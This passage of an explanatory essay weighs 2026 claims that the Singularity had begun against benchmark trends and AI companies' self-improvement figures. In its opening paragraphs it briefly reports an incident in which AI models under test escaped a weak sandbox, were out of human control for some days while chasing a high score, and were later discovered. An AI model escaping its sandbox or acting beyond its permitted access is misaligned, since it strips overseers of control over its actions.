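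James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman, citing this attack as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had launched the test with the usual safeguards off, and that people could still switch AI off. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetence. He told Live Science that engineers build secure sandboxes all the time, and that OpenAI had failed to build one.

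Marcus and Crowcroft are right that better precautions would probably have prevented the attack. That is only partly reassuring, because AI systems could escape again if their owners keep making mistakes. Still, the attack doesn't meet the criterion either, since a Singularity in this sense would require an irreversible loss of control. People lost control of some systems for some days, but they discovered the attack and could respond.

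For other critics, a Singularity required AI that chose its own goals. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group said that a real Singularity would involve machines that set their own goals and sustain themselves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, pointed out that the models in the Hugging Face attack had pursued an objective people gave them, which was to get a high score. His description of the attack is sound, but Good did not require machines to choose their own goals. A machine that designed a better successor on its owners' instructions would still set off the explosion he described.

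Shivam also reports simpler objections from two computer scientists. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, noting that Altman had recently given March 2028 as the date by which AI might be doing a large part of OpenAI's research. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Both objections rest on Good's definition. Someone who uses the word for accelerating change could accept both and still claim that the Singularity had begun, provided that progress had accelerated.

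### Whether progress became faster in 2026

AI can improve suddenly on a single test while improving at a constant rate overall. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special training, was about 0.5 per cent in March 2026. By 24 July it had reached 30.2 per cent, and in September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under its standard conditions. Scores on a single test often rise this way because models fail nearly every problem until they acquire the necessary skill, then improve rapidly until few unsolved problems remain.

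Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests. Each model has scores on only some of them, so Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model that together best explain the scores. This puts old and new models on one scale, even if they have no tests in common. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

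Statisticians look for a break in a series like this by fitting two straight lines that meet at some date, trying every possible date, and keeping the date that leaves the smallest errors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses data up to December 2025 and puts the break in April 2024. The best score rose about 90 per cent faster after that date, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8.

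That analysis ended just before Stripe's start date, but later scores allow a second test. If the index had kept rising by 15 points a year after GPT-5, it would have reached about 166 by the time OpenAI released Astra, or about 176 if the pace had doubled on 1 January. Astra scored 167, almost exactly on the old trend. A separate Epoch AI estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives about 14 points a year since September 2024.

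This rules out a large change at the start of 2026, at least on this measure, but not a small one. A 20 per cent speed-up in January would have added only about two points by September, too little to distinguish from chance variation in when companies released their models. The index's scale is also a convention. A different scale, such as one that doubled whenever this one rose by ten points, would produce a steady upward curve and might put the sharpest bend at a different date.

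If the Singularity is dated by a change in the pace of progress, the case for April 2024 is therefore stronger than the case for January 2026. No one announced a Singularity because of that change at the time, and Epoch AI found it only with another year and a half of data. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight. The 2024 change illustrates this delay, even if it was not the Singularity.

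METR's time horizons should be more sensitive, because they grow by doubling instead of by a fixed number of points. Shivam reports that, by METR's figures, the length of tasks a model completes half the time rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That 180-fold increase is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months on average, which agrees with METR's own estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024.

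Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in November 2025. If the horizon doubled every 89 days, it would have reached about nine and a half hours by early February 2026. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released then, was about twelve hours, somewhat ahead of the trend. One model is too few to establish a break in the trend, and METR revised its method in between, which lowered some recent figures by up to a fifth.

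After that, the measurements stop being useful. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March, as "at least 16 hours", and it considers higher estimates unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. By September, the horizon would have reached about 60 hours if the doubling time had stayed the same, or more than 300 if it had halved, but METR can't tell these apart with its tasks. Using a stricter success rate of 80 per cent, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May that the doubling time was 4.2 months, which gives no sign of acceleration.

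The gaps between new models are a worse guide, though Shivam calls them the clearer signal. According to figures from Forbes, Anthropic took 444 days to follow Claude 3 Opus with Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to release its next leading model and 73 to release the one after that. Each gap was about 40 per cent as long as the one before. Had that continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models by late March 2026. Instead, the average gap for the year has settled at around 60 days. Companies also choose when to call something a new model, so shorter gaps may mean smaller improvements.

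### Whether AI improves itself

A self-sustaining loop could begin before progress became visibly faster. Nat Friedman, an investor and former head of the software site GitHub then working at Meta, told the Stripe conference that the Singularity had started but was still in its "slow part". He said researchers still had to make decisions, hold meetings and sleep, and every leading AI company was trying to remove people from the process. He expected progress to speed up sharply once they succeeded. He therefore placed the start of the Singularity before the loop that Good thought would cause it.

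Shivam argues that self-improvement can be checked, because a system either improves its own successor without human direction or it doesn't. But AI companies are handing their research over to AI systems gradually, and most of the available figures measure how much they have handed over.

Anthropic publishes the most. It says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026. In one internal test of speeding up the code for training a model, Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled person. In another experiment, on an open problem in AI safety, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week.

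These are large differences, but in both cases people had already done some of the hardest work by choosing a problem whose solution a computer could score. In the safety experiment, they had also written the scoring rules. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse at judging which goals to pursue, and says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. This index is the most direct measure so far of the self-improvement loop, and it shows the fastest change in any of the evidence from 2026. The figures are entirely self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

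The share can't be used to predict when the loop will close. It would reach 100 per cent in early 2028 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or in November 2026 if it kept growing by the same factor. Neither projection allows for the likelihood that Claude took over the easiest parts first.

A share of 26 per cent also implies only a modest effect on the pace of research. If Claude finished its part instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would run about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require a share of at least half. The true speed-up could be larger because AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead, but Anthropic had not announced a sustained doubling of its pace by early October.

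OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can complete well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do, while people still set the priorities. By its own figures, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Its target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028, the month Russell mentioned.

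Outsiders have been less impressed. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is only two cases, but they point to the same weakness in judgement that Anthropic found. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, looked at OpenAI's models' scores on real research tasks and saw no clear improvement.

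A request from AI researchers also suggests that the self-improvement loop had not closed by the summer. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at leading companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could track. They probably would not have asked for preparations if they had thought this was already happening.

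Epoch AI's index is also evidence against a loop, since it rose no faster in 2026 even as Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research. But Anthropic and its competitors did much of the work behind the mid-2026 models before AI led more than a small part of it. If the larger share matters, the effect should appear in the 2027 models. If the index kept rising at the same rate through 2027, that would be much stronger evidence against a loop than the trend so far.

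The table compares the year's claims with the evidence, along with the two changes that would have supported them.

| Claim | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, January and July: the Singularity has begun | None, only examples | Impossible to test |
| Hassabis, May: humanity is in the foothills | None | Fits the evidence but gives no start date |
| Altman, July: humanity is in the Singularity | None, and no single tipping point | Impossible to date |
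| Stripe, August: it began on 1 January | A jump in long-run trends, such as the creation of firms | Firm creation rose, but it also jumped in 2020, and the day is arbitrary |
| Clark, October: it began this year | AI makes science progress faster than people can easily follow | Partly met in mathematics; he expects the general speed-up in the coming years |
| Progress in AI became faster in 2026 | A steeper rise in Epoch AI's index | No visible change; the last clear break was in April 2024 |
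| Progress in AI became faster in 2026 | A shorter doubling time for METR's horizons | Unknown, because the newest models exceed what METR can measure |
| AI research sustains itself | AI systems design their successors without human direction | Not met; by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26 per cent of its research in August |
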